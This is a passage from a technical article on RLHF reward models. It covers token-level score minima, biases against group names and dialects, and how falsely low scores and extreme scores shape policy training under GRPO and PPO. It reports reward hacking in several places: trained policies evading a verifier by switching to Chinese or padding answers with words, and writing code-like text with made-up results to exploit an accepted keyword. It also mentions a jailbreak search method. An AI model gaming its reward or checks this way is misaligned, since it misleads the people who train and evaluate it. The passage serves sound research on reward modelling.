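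Other models have stranger lists. The twenty lowest-scoring tokens of a 27-billion-parameter model that ranked second on the leaderboard include "airlines", "semesters" and "glanced". Another model's list includes Venezuela, Syria and Crimea, and a third includes Democrats and Republicans. None of these is a good answer to the question, but it's hard to see why they should score below nearly everything else in the vocabulary.

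*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, reports that the two small models were trained on the same preference data, so a difference in the data can't explain their different minima. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) identifies the data as version 0.2 of Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. The shared data counts against the earlier interpretation by Christian and colleagues, who took the contrast as a sign of different training goals, with more emphasis on harmlessness in the Gemma-based model and on helpfulness in the Llama-based one.

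Part of the explanation is that the vocabularies differ. Many of the code fragments at the bottom of the Llama-based model's ranking aren't single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Among tokens that exist in both vocabularies, fewer than half of the Llama-based model's twenty lowest are code, and most of the rest are words for violence or for groups of people, much as in the Gemma-based model. The lowest of these shared tokens is "homosexual".

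The base model, the language model that the developer turned into a reward model, probably matters too. The follow-up used 54 prompts, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst, to compare how reward models ranked words for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The team then trained its own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then stayed about the same. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even that many did not close a similar gap between either family and a third, Qwen.

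The two small models may be unusually close to their base models. Their developer used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues found a large gap in reward models of this type even after more than 630,000 comparisons. Those experiments tracked words for values rather than the bottom of the ranking, so the base model is a plausible but unproven cause of the different minima.

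Reward models can also give more common words higher scores. After adjusting for emotional tone, the original study found that this effect was significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that this, too, comes from the base model, which learned to predict common words more often. A suitable answer could then score lower just because it is an uncommon word.

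The follow-up also came across very low scores that are close to meaningless. The formula for the optimal policy in RLHF can be turned around, so that the difference between two language models defines a reward. If p is a token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama, then log q − log p is, up to a scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Suppose that for some junk token p is 10⁻¹² and q is 10⁻¹⁸. The difference is −13.8, an extreme score for a token that neither model would ever produce. To keep such tokens from dominating the ranking, the team weighted the difference by the average probability:

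score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The junk token's score is now about −7 × 10⁻¹². In a comparison of two small models on the "greatest thing" prompt, a formatting marker had the lowest weighted score and "Love" had the next lowest. "Love" is a good answer, and its low score means only that Llama gives it less often than Gemma does.

### Names of groups

Christian and colleagues found many tokens that score low on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, which would not happen if reward models simply treated the two as opposites. The researchers added each token's two scores and listed the lowest sums. The lists contain code fragments, profanity and slurs, as well as ordinary names of ethnic, national, religious and sexual groups. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, these group names make up 14 of the 20 lowest entries, including "Germans" and "Whites".

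Low scores for the names of groups of people can be justified. Calling a group the worst thing ever is hateful, so that answer deserves its low score. A careful labeler might also mark down an answer that calls a group the best thing ever, which is odd at least. But the ranking for the positive prompt is harder to defend, since some of these names score about as low as words for murder.

The team compared the reward models' rankings with an outside human ranking from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts from Wikipedia and choose which they rank higher. The data covered 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users among more than 7,000 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" The human ranking put "Black people" at about 203rd place, and the reward models put it at 6,591st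 on average. "Human sexual activity" was 45th in the human ranking and 5,913th in the reward models' ranking.

The site's users are not a representative sample. They also see pictures, and their question, "which do you rank higher?", is looser than the one used to test the reward models. These differences could easily move an item by hundreds of places, but they probably can't account for a drop of more than 6,000. That drop is the study's best evidence that some scores for group names are falsely low.

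The comparison also found the opposite error. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most reward models placed it substantially higher. The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.19 among the users' top 100 items and 0.08 among their bottom 100, so the models agreed with users even less about which bad things are worst than about which good things are best.

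### How a feature acquires a penalty

Christian and colleagues think the low scores for group names come from the training data. If these names appear mostly in rejected answers, perhaps because those answers are hateful, a reward model can learn to penalize the names themselves. Older hate-speech detectors similarly flagged harmless sentences containing words like "Muslim".

A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a score is a sum of contributions from an answer's features, and one feature contributes w. Consider only the comparisons where exactly one answer has the feature, and assume that the answers are otherwise equally good. If the answer with the feature wins a fraction q of them, the training loss is lowest when σ(w) = q, which gives

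w = log(q / (1 − q)).

The feature has no effect on the score at q = 0.5 and lowers it by 2.2 points at q = 0.1. If answers with the feature never win, w has no lower limit, like the score of an output that loses every comparison.

Comparisons record which answer lost but not the reason. Suppose a group's name appears in the data only as part of an insult, and answers with the insult win 10% of the time. The name and the insult always occur together, so the data determine only their combined contribution to the reward, −2.2. If both contributions start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts, and each ends up at −1.1. A polite answer that mentions the group therefore loses 1.1 points, and its predicted chance of beating an equally good answer that doesn't is 25%, although no labeler has rejected a polite mention. A real network can learn to treat a word differently in different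 contexts, but only if the data contain comparisons that distinguish them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found direct evidence of such imbalances, though for other features, in 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data. When only one answer was formatted as a list, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4%. By the formula above, a list would be worth 0.64 points and jargon 0.18. Since only differences between scores matter, rewarding jargon has the same effect as penalizing plain language.

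For each feature, GPT-4o wrote two versions of the same answer, one with the feature and one without. Reward models scored the plain version below the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, although people preferred the version with jargon in only 20.9%.

In the experiment most relevant here, the team took Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The table shows the change in how often the version with the feature outscored the version without it.

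| Feature added to rejected answers | Change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 |
| List format | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 |

The original chosen answer was already better in each of these pairs, so a reward model could have fitted them without using the added feature. In at least three of the five cases, it still learned to penalize the feature from no more than a thousand examples.

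Bharadwaj's team intended this effect, since they were trying to remove falsely high scores for vague or padded answers. But the extra training may have lowered the scores of flattering answers too much. The reward models already favored flattering answers less often than people did, and after the training their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4% of pairs. That increase is within the margin of error, but it is consistent with the training having unintentionally made the scores of flattering answers falsely low.

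None of the five features is a group name. The experiment makes Christian's explanation more believable, but confirming it would require counting how often group names appear in chosen and rejected answers.

### From single tokens to strings

One-token answers are unusual inputs for a reward model trained on full replies. Scoring even every two-token string from Gemma's vocabulary would take about 65 billion evaluations, so Christian and colleagues tested longer answers with a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which other researchers had designed to find text that makes a chatbot break its rules. The method starts with a string and repeatedly uses the network's gradients to propose replacements for individual tokens, keeping the number of tokens fixed. The team adapted it to push the reward as high or as low as possible and ran it on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model.

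| Answer length | Prompt | Highest score found | Lowest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token (exhaustive) | "greatest thing", in one word | 4.6 | −9.6 |
| 3 tokens | "greatest thing", in one word | 9.4 | −12.6 |
| About 20 tokens | "best thing", any length | 9.7 | −17.0 |

From 3 to about 20 tokens, the highest score barely rose, while the lowest fell by another 4.4 points. This reward model can therefore give scores below the flat floor found among single tokens. Part of the drop may come from the change of prompt. The search can also miss better solutions, so the true maximum could be higher and the true minimum lower.

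This model's lowest-scoring single tokens were slurs and words for violence, but its lowest-scoring long strings were nearly all code fragments and markup with no meaning. These strings scored about as low on "What is the worst thing ever?", at −16.0. One search started from a list of the model's highest-scoring single tokens, including "love", "wonder" and "bliss", and still ended in code, at −16.3. Among the two- and three-token results, the name of a religious group appeared next to code fragments on both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompts.

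So this model scores harmful words lowest only in very short answers. A policy trained to lower the reward, as in the sign-error run, also wouldn't necessarily end up writing code fragments, because it starts from text it is already likely to produce, whereas the search could swap in any token.

### Whole answers

Low scores for whole answers are harder to study because no one can list every possible answer and sort them by score. Existing studies instead compare pairs of answers that differ in one respect, and dialect is the best-documented case.

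In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used a set of grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench prompts and their answers, none involving code, from mainstream American English into African American Language, the variety of English associated with Black speakers in the United States and Canada. All 17 reward models they tested scored the translated answers lower than the originals, with effect sizes between 0.44 and 1.03 (by convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one). The models also identified the better answer less often in the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average.

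The result is less consistent on text that people wrote. The team also scored 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language and their human translations into mainstream English. Six reward models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored them significantly lower, and two showed no clear difference. Neither test is conclusive. The texts in the second test had no prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model. In the first test, some of the penalty may be for awkward text, because student speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one part of the rule-based translation at only 3 out of 5.

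*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) compared scores for single tokens with scores for full answers. Tokens that occur only in the African American dialect scored higher in isolation than tokens that occur only in standard English. In complete reasoning, however, dialect text could score lower, by an amount that varied with the task and the reward model. In those cases, a ranking of single tokens would have predicted the wrong direction for the difference.

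The token lists have other limits. The original study used three main prompts, all in English, and the follow-up's 54 prompts are variations on the same question about the greatest or worst thing. The ten models were small by current standards, and no major AI company had released its own reward model when the study came out. Christian and colleagues did show that the lowest-scoring tokens can be strange, can differ between models trained on the same preference data, and can include terms that people rank far higher. It is still an open question which full-length answers a modern reward model would score lowest, since the dialect studies measured how far scores shift between two versions of a text and did not search for the lowest-scoring text.

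## Why a reward-seeking policy is often unharmed by falsely low scores

The evidence on group names and dialects suggests that reward models give some decent answers falsely low scores. These errors may do little damage in training. A policy that seeks reward moves away from low-scoring outputs whether their scores are right or wrong, so the damage depends on which outputs it moves toward instead. Shang and colleagues analyzed this for a simplified policy and classified reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial, with some falsely low scores speeding up learning.

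### The simplified policy

As before, the policy answers a single prompt and trains on exact gradients with no KL penalty. Each output y has a list of numbers φ(y), its features, and the policy has one adjustable weight per feature. An output's logit is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The logit of y then changes at the rate

π(y) · adv(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + the sum, over all other outputs z, of π(z) · adv(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩.

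Here π is an output's current probability and adv is its advantage. The inner product ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ is large when two outputs have similar features and zero when they have nothing in common. If no outputs share features and every feature list has length 1, the sum disappears and leaves probability × advantage, the output's push. (Many training methods also divide advantages by the spread of the rewards, and some losses push an output down regardless of its probability. Neither applies here.)

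The categories follow from this equation.

| Error in the learned score | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Benign | The policy moves away from the output anyway |
| Wrong score for an output that is improbable at the start | Benign | The output barely affects the gradient |
| Low score for a mediocre output that starts out more probable than the best one | Beneficial | The policy doesn't stall on that output |
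| Bad output scores above the best one | Harmful | Reward hacking |
| Bad but probable output gets a middling score | Harmful | The policy can stall on that output |

Training on exact gradients never lowers the average learned reward, so an output that starts below the average stays below it, and its own contribution to each update always lowers its probability. The policy will therefore stop producing such an answer if it is bad, whether the reward model scores it at −0.5 or −0.9. Shang and colleagues make an exception for the output with the highest true reward, because losing that output does harm.

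### Mediocre outputs attract probability

The four-output example shows how a falsely low score can help. The table gives each output's push at the start of training, first with correct scores, then with a false score of −0.8 for B, the mediocre output, and finally with the same false score for A, the excellent one.

| Output | Starting probability | Correct scores | B at −0.8 | A at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
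| A, excellent | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.154 | −0.081 |
| B, mediocre | 0.60 | 0.129 | −0.159 | 0.237 |
| C, poor but fluent | 0.29 | −0.199 | 0.010 | −0.146 |
| D, gibberish | 0.01 | −0.012 | −0.005 | −0.010 |

With correct scores, B's share rises to about 75%, and A needs about 17 units of time to reach half of the outputs. (At a learning rate of 0.1, one unit is ten gradient steps.)

If B falsely scores −0.8, the average learned reward drops to −0.535. A's advantage almost doubles, B's turns negative, and A makes up half of the outputs after about 5 units. The average is now just below C's score, so C's advantage becomes slightly positive, and its share rises from 29% to about 33% before falling.

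A KL penalty makes the benefit permanent. With β = 0.5, the false score cancels B's higher initial probability, so A's share under the optimal policy rises from 34% to 76% and the average true reward rises from 0.56 to 0.76. The drawback is that C's share also rises, from 5% to 11%.

If A instead gets a false score of −0.8, the policy settles on B, and its true reward ends at 0.4 rather than 1.0, even with longer training.

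B's lead over A under correct scores is short-lived here because A starts at 10%. If A instead starts at 1% and B at 69%, B's push is 0.186 and A's is only 0.009. A's logit still rises, but its probability falls because B's logit rises much faster. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) notes that this can happen under ordinary policy gradient training. Mei, Xiao and colleagues had earlier named the underlying problem the "softmax gravity well" in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020).

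A policy that has concentrated on B moves away from it slowly. If only A and B remain, A needs about 11 units to grow from 10% to half of the outputs, 90 units from 1%, and 840 from 0.1%. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) contains a general bound of this kind. After t steps, the policy's shortfall in reward is at most 5/(t · c²), where c is the lowest probability that the best output has had so far. The bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after 10,000 steps if c is 0.1, but only after a million steps if c is 0.01.

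Those results did not explain how a policy comes to concentrate on a mediocre output. Shang and colleagues prove that this can happen even with correct scores. With correct scores, the time to get close to the best reward is at least a constant times p^(−14/13), where p is the best output's initial probability. If the mediocre output instead gets the lowest score, the time is at most a constant times p^(−1). The difference between the two times grows without limit as p shrinks.

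The guaranteed ratio of the two times grows without limit, but slowly. The exponents differ by only 1/13, so making the best output a million times rarer raises the ratio by a factor of about 3. The proof also requires special conditions. For true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must start with between 4% and 8% of the probability, and the best output with less than about one in a million. But the effect also appeared outside those conditions, in small experiments with the same rewards. The best output started at 5%, 10% or 15% and the mediocre one at 50%, and the policy still stalled on the mediocre output. When the mediocre output scored −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

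### Why bad outputs prolong the stall

B keeps its positive advantage only because worse outputs hold the average below B's own reward. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, make this precise for three outputs. When nearly all the probability is on the mediocre output, the best output's logit grows faster than the mediocre one's only if

P(best) / P(worst) ≥ (r_mediocre − r_worst) / (2 · (r_best − r_mediocre)).

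For outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the best output must be at least four times as probable as the worst. Mei and Osband started with a policy that produced these outputs 1%, 5% and 94% of the time, respectively. Ordinary training shifted the policy toward the 0.9 output, and the policy took more than 7,000 iterations to move away from that output.

Under the formula, errors that Shang and colleagues call benign can still have a side effect. Suppose the reward model gives C −0.9 instead of −0.5. The policy abandons C either way, but the lower score also lowers the average, so the scores of A and B are both further above it. B gains more because it is more probable. A's push rises from 0.082 to 0.093 and B's from 0.129 to 0.199, so the policy leans further toward B. The final result is the same, but training may take longer to reach it.

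To remedy this, Mei and Osband shrink the contribution of outputs with negative advantage, especially rare ones. In their example, this makes the escape much faster.

### When the best answer scores too low

How much the exception for the best output matters depends on how often reward models underrate the best answers. Maths problems are a good way to check this, because every correct answer deserves the top score. Developers often train on them with a verifier, a program or model that gives 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest.

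Verifiers often reject correct answers. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a language-model verifier that rejected 16.2% of correct answers on a standard maths test, and a reward model that rejected 39.2% of correct answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. *TinyV* (2025) examined rule-based verifiers and found that the most common causes of these false rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

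If rejections were random, they would mainly slow training down. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) model errors as random noise, with one rate for wrongly rejected answers and another for wrongly accepted ones. With the survey's second set of figures, a correct answer would earn 0.61 on average and a wrong one 0.02. The gap is smaller than 1, but it still favors correct answers.

Formatting errors aren't random, though, and a policy could learn to avoid whatever triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two language models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, that got about 20% of the sums right before training and 90% after training with a correct verifier. They then deliberately added errors to the verifier.

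In one test, the verifier rejected correct answers that used a common marker for formulas. The policies stopped using the marker and became about as accurate as with the correct verifier, but took longer. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Accuracy still recovered, after a longer delay. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that kept the language detector from classifying its answers as English.

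Wrongly accepted answers did more damage than wrongly rejected ones. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to almost zero, because the policies wrote code-like text with made-up results.

The policies recovered from false rejections because a correct answer can take many forms, and the verifier still accepted some of them. The four-output example behaves similarly if A has two equally good wordings, each with 5% probability, and only one gets the false score of −0.8. The other wording has a push of 0.045, compared with 0.183 for B, so the policy favors B even more strongly at first, but it can still eventually reach an excellent answer.

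However, accuracy doesn't measure everything users care about. A user who asks a question in English probably doesn't want a reply in Chinese, even if the sums are correct. Egashira and colleagues also point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject area, the policy can't learn anything in that area.

The effect of a penalty on a group's name depends on the prompt. If every plausible answer contains the name, the penalty lowers all their scores equally and has no effect. If good answers need the name and evasive ones don't, the penalty lowers the score of every version of the best answer, and training can favor evading the question.

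### When outputs share features

So far each output had its own logit, so lowering B's logit did not directly change A's. A language model computes all its outputs with the same weights, so the second part of the logit equation matters. A good and a mediocre answer to the same question may share much of their text.

Suppose A and B have feature lists of length 1 with an inner product of 0.95, and B gets the false score of −0.8. A's own push is still 0.154, but B's negative push now carries over to A:

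0.154 − 0.95 × 0.159 = 0.002 (before rounding the pushes).

C, the poor answer, shares no features with either and keeps its push of 0.010, so its logit now grows faster than the excellent answer's. The false score helped when the outputs were independent, but it is harmful here.

Shang and colleagues prove that the damage from a falsely low score can be permanent. When the best and mediocre outputs are similar enough, and some further conditions hold, giving the mediocre output a very low score prevents the policy from reaching the best one, which it could reach with correct scores. If the true rewards were 1 for the best output and 0.8 for the mediocre one, the average true reward would never exceed about 0.82.

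If the inner product is negative, raising the probability of one output lowers the probability of the other. Scoring a mediocre output correctly then delays learning even more, and for some starting policies the average true reward never exceeds the mediocre output's reward. A falsely low score for the mediocre output therefore helps more.

The same error can be beneficial or harmful depending on how the policy represents its outputs, so we can't determine an error's category from the reward model alone. Shang and colleagues leave some degrees of similarity for future work.

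### Many prompts and few samples

Real training covers thousands of prompts at once, and features can connect outputs across prompts. Imagine one feature, such as giving a precise number, that marks B on one prompt and A on another. The first prompt has the false score of −0.8 for B, and the second has correct scores. The feature's weight changes at a rate of

−0.159 + 0.082 = −0.077.

Training therefore makes precise numbers less likely in answers to the second prompt, where the best answer includes them. If the policy had been trained on the first prompt alone, the false score would have improved its answers to that prompt.

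The theory doesn't cover such conflicts, which also limit the remedy proposed by Mei and Osband. They construct a case with shared parameters in which their method can stop at a policy that isn't the best. In tests on images of handwritten digits, where a neural network shared its parameters across inputs, the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than ordinary training.

Exact gradients are another simplification, because they include every possible output, while real training samples a few outputs per prompt. With four samples, A is missing 66% of the time if its probability is 10%, and 96% of the time if its probability is 1%. Training can then only compare the other outputs. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) warns that noisy updates can concentrate a policy on poor actions and that escaping then takes a lot of experience. When Shang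 and colleagues repeated their small experiments with sampled outputs, the policy stalled on mediocre outputs, as it had with exact gradients.

### Long training

Errors on improbable outputs are harmless only while those outputs stay improbable. For a language model, the relevant probability is the total across all outputs with wrong scores, since almost any long answer is improbable by itself.

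Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward. Up to time T, no set of outputs differs in probability between the two policies by more than ε, provided that the outputs with wrong scores start with a total probability of at most

2ε / (Δ · exp(10 · B² · T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B the length of the longest feature list. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about one in a million for T = 1 and 4 in 100 billion for T = 2. The guarantee therefore covers only short training or extremely rare outputs. It is a worst-case bound, and real policies may stay close for much longer.

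Training time also explains why this result doesn't contradict the earlier theorem about rare harmful answers. In that example, a one-in-a-million harmful answer dominated the optimal policy. But with independent logits and no KL penalty, exact-gradient training would need about 310,000 units of time to raise that answer's probability to 50%. If the harmful answer started at 1%, 34 units would be enough.

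The same delay limits the harm from underrating a rare excellent answer. If A started as one in a million outputs and competed only with B, it would need about 830,000 units to reach half of the outputs, even with a correct score. In a short run, a falsely low score does no harm because the policy wouldn't have learned to produce A often anyway.

Shared features can make these times much shorter, since a rare kind of output may become common along with similar ones. Egashira and colleagues found that some wrongly accepted phrases that were rare at first became frequent during training because they tended to occur in correct solutions. Rare phrases that tended to occur in wrong solutions became rarer and had no effect. So an output's starting probability isn't enough to tell whether an error will stay harmless.

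### Partial credit

Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models whose answers had to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb and beginning each word with the next letter of the alphabet. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint. The other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise, so it gave the lowest score to mediocre answers, which satisfied only one.

When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the policy could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work well.

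The all-or-nothing reward was unreliable, though, because a low score for mediocre answers helps only if the policy already produces some better ones. In the main experiment, policies trained with it learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest, because a policy has to produce fully correct answers by chance often enough to learn from them. With some other pairs of constraints, policies learned both with partial credit but not with the all-or-nothing reward.

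### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, counts all wrongly ranked pairs equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware version, which counts a pair as correct if

score of the worse output < the larger of (score of the better output, policy's average score).

It forgives a wrong ranking when the worse output scores below average, since the policy will move away from that output anyway.

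In the example, harm-aware accuracy is the same for a helpful error and a harmful one. Giving B the false score of −0.8 speeds up learning. The reward model then ranks five of the six pairs correctly, and harm-aware accuracy is also 5/6. The misranked pair counts as an error because C scores slightly above the average. Giving A the false score instead lowers true reward by 0.6. Ordinary accuracy falls to 4/6, but harm-aware accuracy is still 5/6 because the wrong ranking of A and C isn't counted when C scores below the average. The measure doesn't distinguish the two errors because it includes no information about which output is the best available.

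To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, with a separate reward model as the "gold" standard. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of accuracy and the gain in gold score, calculated from the published averages (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship). It also shows how much of the best possible gain a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

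| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, ordinary accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy did better for both Llama policies, where it identified the best reward model. It made little or no difference to the correlations for the other two policies, and for OLMo it led to a worse choice of reward model. With only 13 reward models per policy, correlations of this size are uncertain. Giving less weight to improbable outputs didn't consistently help, so errors on such outputs are probably not the main reason ordinary accuracy predicts so poorly. When the team measured accuracy on a standard benchmark instead of the training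 prompts, the correlations were negative.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) had already shown that more accurate reward models don't necessarily train better policies, and that the same reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another. In the new experiments, a reward model with 1.8 billion parameters ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly and gave the OLMo policy its largest gain, 0.28. But it lowered the gold score of the smaller Llama policy by 1.95, and a GPT judge preferred the trained policy to the original in only 0.9% of comparisons. The reward model's harm-aware accuracy for the Llama policy was 85.0%, higher than that of four reward models that improved that policy.

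## How very low scores distort updates

In the simplified policy, a falsely low score on a poor answer did little harm, however low it was. Practical training methods are more sensitive to the size of a low score because they sample a few outputs at a time and judge scores against one another. One extreme score can therefore change the updates for every output sampled with it.

### From a score to an update

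*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which is usually run with a second network, the critic. The critic predicts the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually get. The reward model scores the finished answer, and each token's advantage depends on how far that score is above or below the critic's prediction.

Suppose the critic predicts a score of 0.7 for an answer. If the answer scores 0.4, the last token's advantage is −0.3, ignoring the KL penalty. If it scores −10, the advantage is −10.7, about 36 times as large. The critic's loss uses the square of this gap, so the answer's contribution rises from 0.09 to 114. The critic uses the same weights for all prompts, so its predictions for other prompts may fall too. If its prediction for another prompt drops from 0.7 to 0.3, the advantage of an answer to that prompt that scores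 0.6 changes from −0.1 to +0.3.

PPO clips changes in probability, not rewards. With a common setting, the loss stops pushing a token's probability down once it has fallen by 20%, but until then an extreme advantage has its full effect.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of outputs (64 in that paper) and gives every token in an output the advantage

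(output's reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

An extreme score affects both the average and the standard deviation. The clipping step gave no protection in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, because they used only one update per batch and the probabilities had not yet changed at that point.

### One extreme score in a group of four

In this example, four outputs have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the 0.4 then changes to −10. The table shows the advantages under GRPO and three possible remedies.

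| Output | GRPO, fourth at 0.4 | GRPO, fourth at −10 | −10 clipped to −1 | −10, no division | −10, median-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1.0) | 1.34 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Second (0.8) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Third (0.6) | −0.45 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Fourth | −1.34 | −1.73 | −1.70 | −8.1 | −53.5 |
| Gap between first and third | 1.79 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

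With the extreme score, GRPO reinforces the third output almost as strongly as the first. Any score below 0 for the fourth output lowers the average enough to make the third output's advantage positive. This isn't a mistake if the fourth output deserves −10, because the third is then better than average. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) notes that subtracting a baseline leaves the training objective unchanged, while dividing by the standard deviation changes it. The division also shrinks the gap between the first and third outputs' advantages by a factor of about 20.

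Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* that, as one score in a group of any size G falls without limit, its advantage approaches −√(G − 1) and all the others approach 1/√(G − 1). GRPO therefore limits how hard it pushes the extreme output down, but it loses the differences among the other outputs' scores.

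In a larger group, an extreme score shrinks the gaps between the other scores less, but the group is more likely to contain one. With the same spread among the other scores, a group of 16 would keep about 9% of the original gap and a group of 64 about 17%, compared with 5% here. But if 1% of outputs get an extreme score, 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64 contain at least one. In a group of two, an extreme score has no extra effect. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between two scores, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10.

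Li and colleagues measured the effect on saved scores from a real reward model. They took 5,000 groups of 16 answers, shifted one score at a time, and calculated how much of the difference among the other 15 advantages remained. A shift of four standard deviations (taken across all prompts) left 14.5% of it, and a shift of 16 left 3.6%. Scores within a typical group varied only about a seventh as much, so a score that is ordinary for the whole dataset can be extreme in its group. By their formula, lowering an average answer's score by one overall standard deviation would roughly halve the differences among the others.

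### What the remedies give up

Clipping the −10 to −1 restores some of the gap, but the third output still has a positive advantage. A higher floor would protect the other outputs better. However, clipping makes all scores below the floor equal, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores all fall below it.

Without the division, the first and third outputs keep their original difference of 0.4, but nothing limits the size of the update. The fourth output's advantage of −8.1 is 27 times what it would be if its score were 0.4. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops the division for a different reason: dividing gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the rewards are equal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing also amplifies noise on these prompts.

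The evidence for omitting the division depends on the kind of reward. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), omitting it improved both quality and variety with a Bradley-Terry reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little difference on school maths problems, where two runs without the division reached accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. That experiment used a one-billion-parameter policy and lasted only 80 steps.

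Omitting the division also makes many updates smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one output in a group of eight succeeds, the advantages shrink by a factor of nearly 3. For groups of 64 to 128, the factor can be around 10. A developer who omits the division may therefore need to adjust the learning rate.

Another approach is to replace the average with the median, which one extreme score hardly moves. *MC-GRPO* (2026) does this to protect small groups from occasional high scores, and also replaces the standard deviation with the median distance from the median. In the example, the first three outputs get the same advantages as if the fourth had scored 0.4, but the fourth gets −53.5. Li and colleagues prove that if a method only subtracts a center and divides by a shared scale, either the extreme output's advantage grows without limit or the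 differences among the others vanish.

The proposed solution is to bound each score's distance from the center before dividing. After a shift of 16 standard deviations, this kept 52% of the differences among the other advantages, while a robust center alone kept 3.5%. These measurements used saved scores with artificial shifts, so they don't show how often real reward models produce such outliers. The benefit in training was smaller. On five maths benchmarks, a policy trained with a reward model and this change gained 1.0 percentage point on average over three runs.

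### Experiments on reward shaping

Reward shaping means transforming the reward model's score before training the policy on it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several transformations under PPO, using a policy with 2 billion parameters. The table shows the results after one pass through the training prompts. The win rate is measured against the starting policy by an AI judge and corrected for length. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

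| Transformation | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, for comparison | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| None | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Subtract running mean, divide by running standard deviation | 0.0 | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 | 3,096 |
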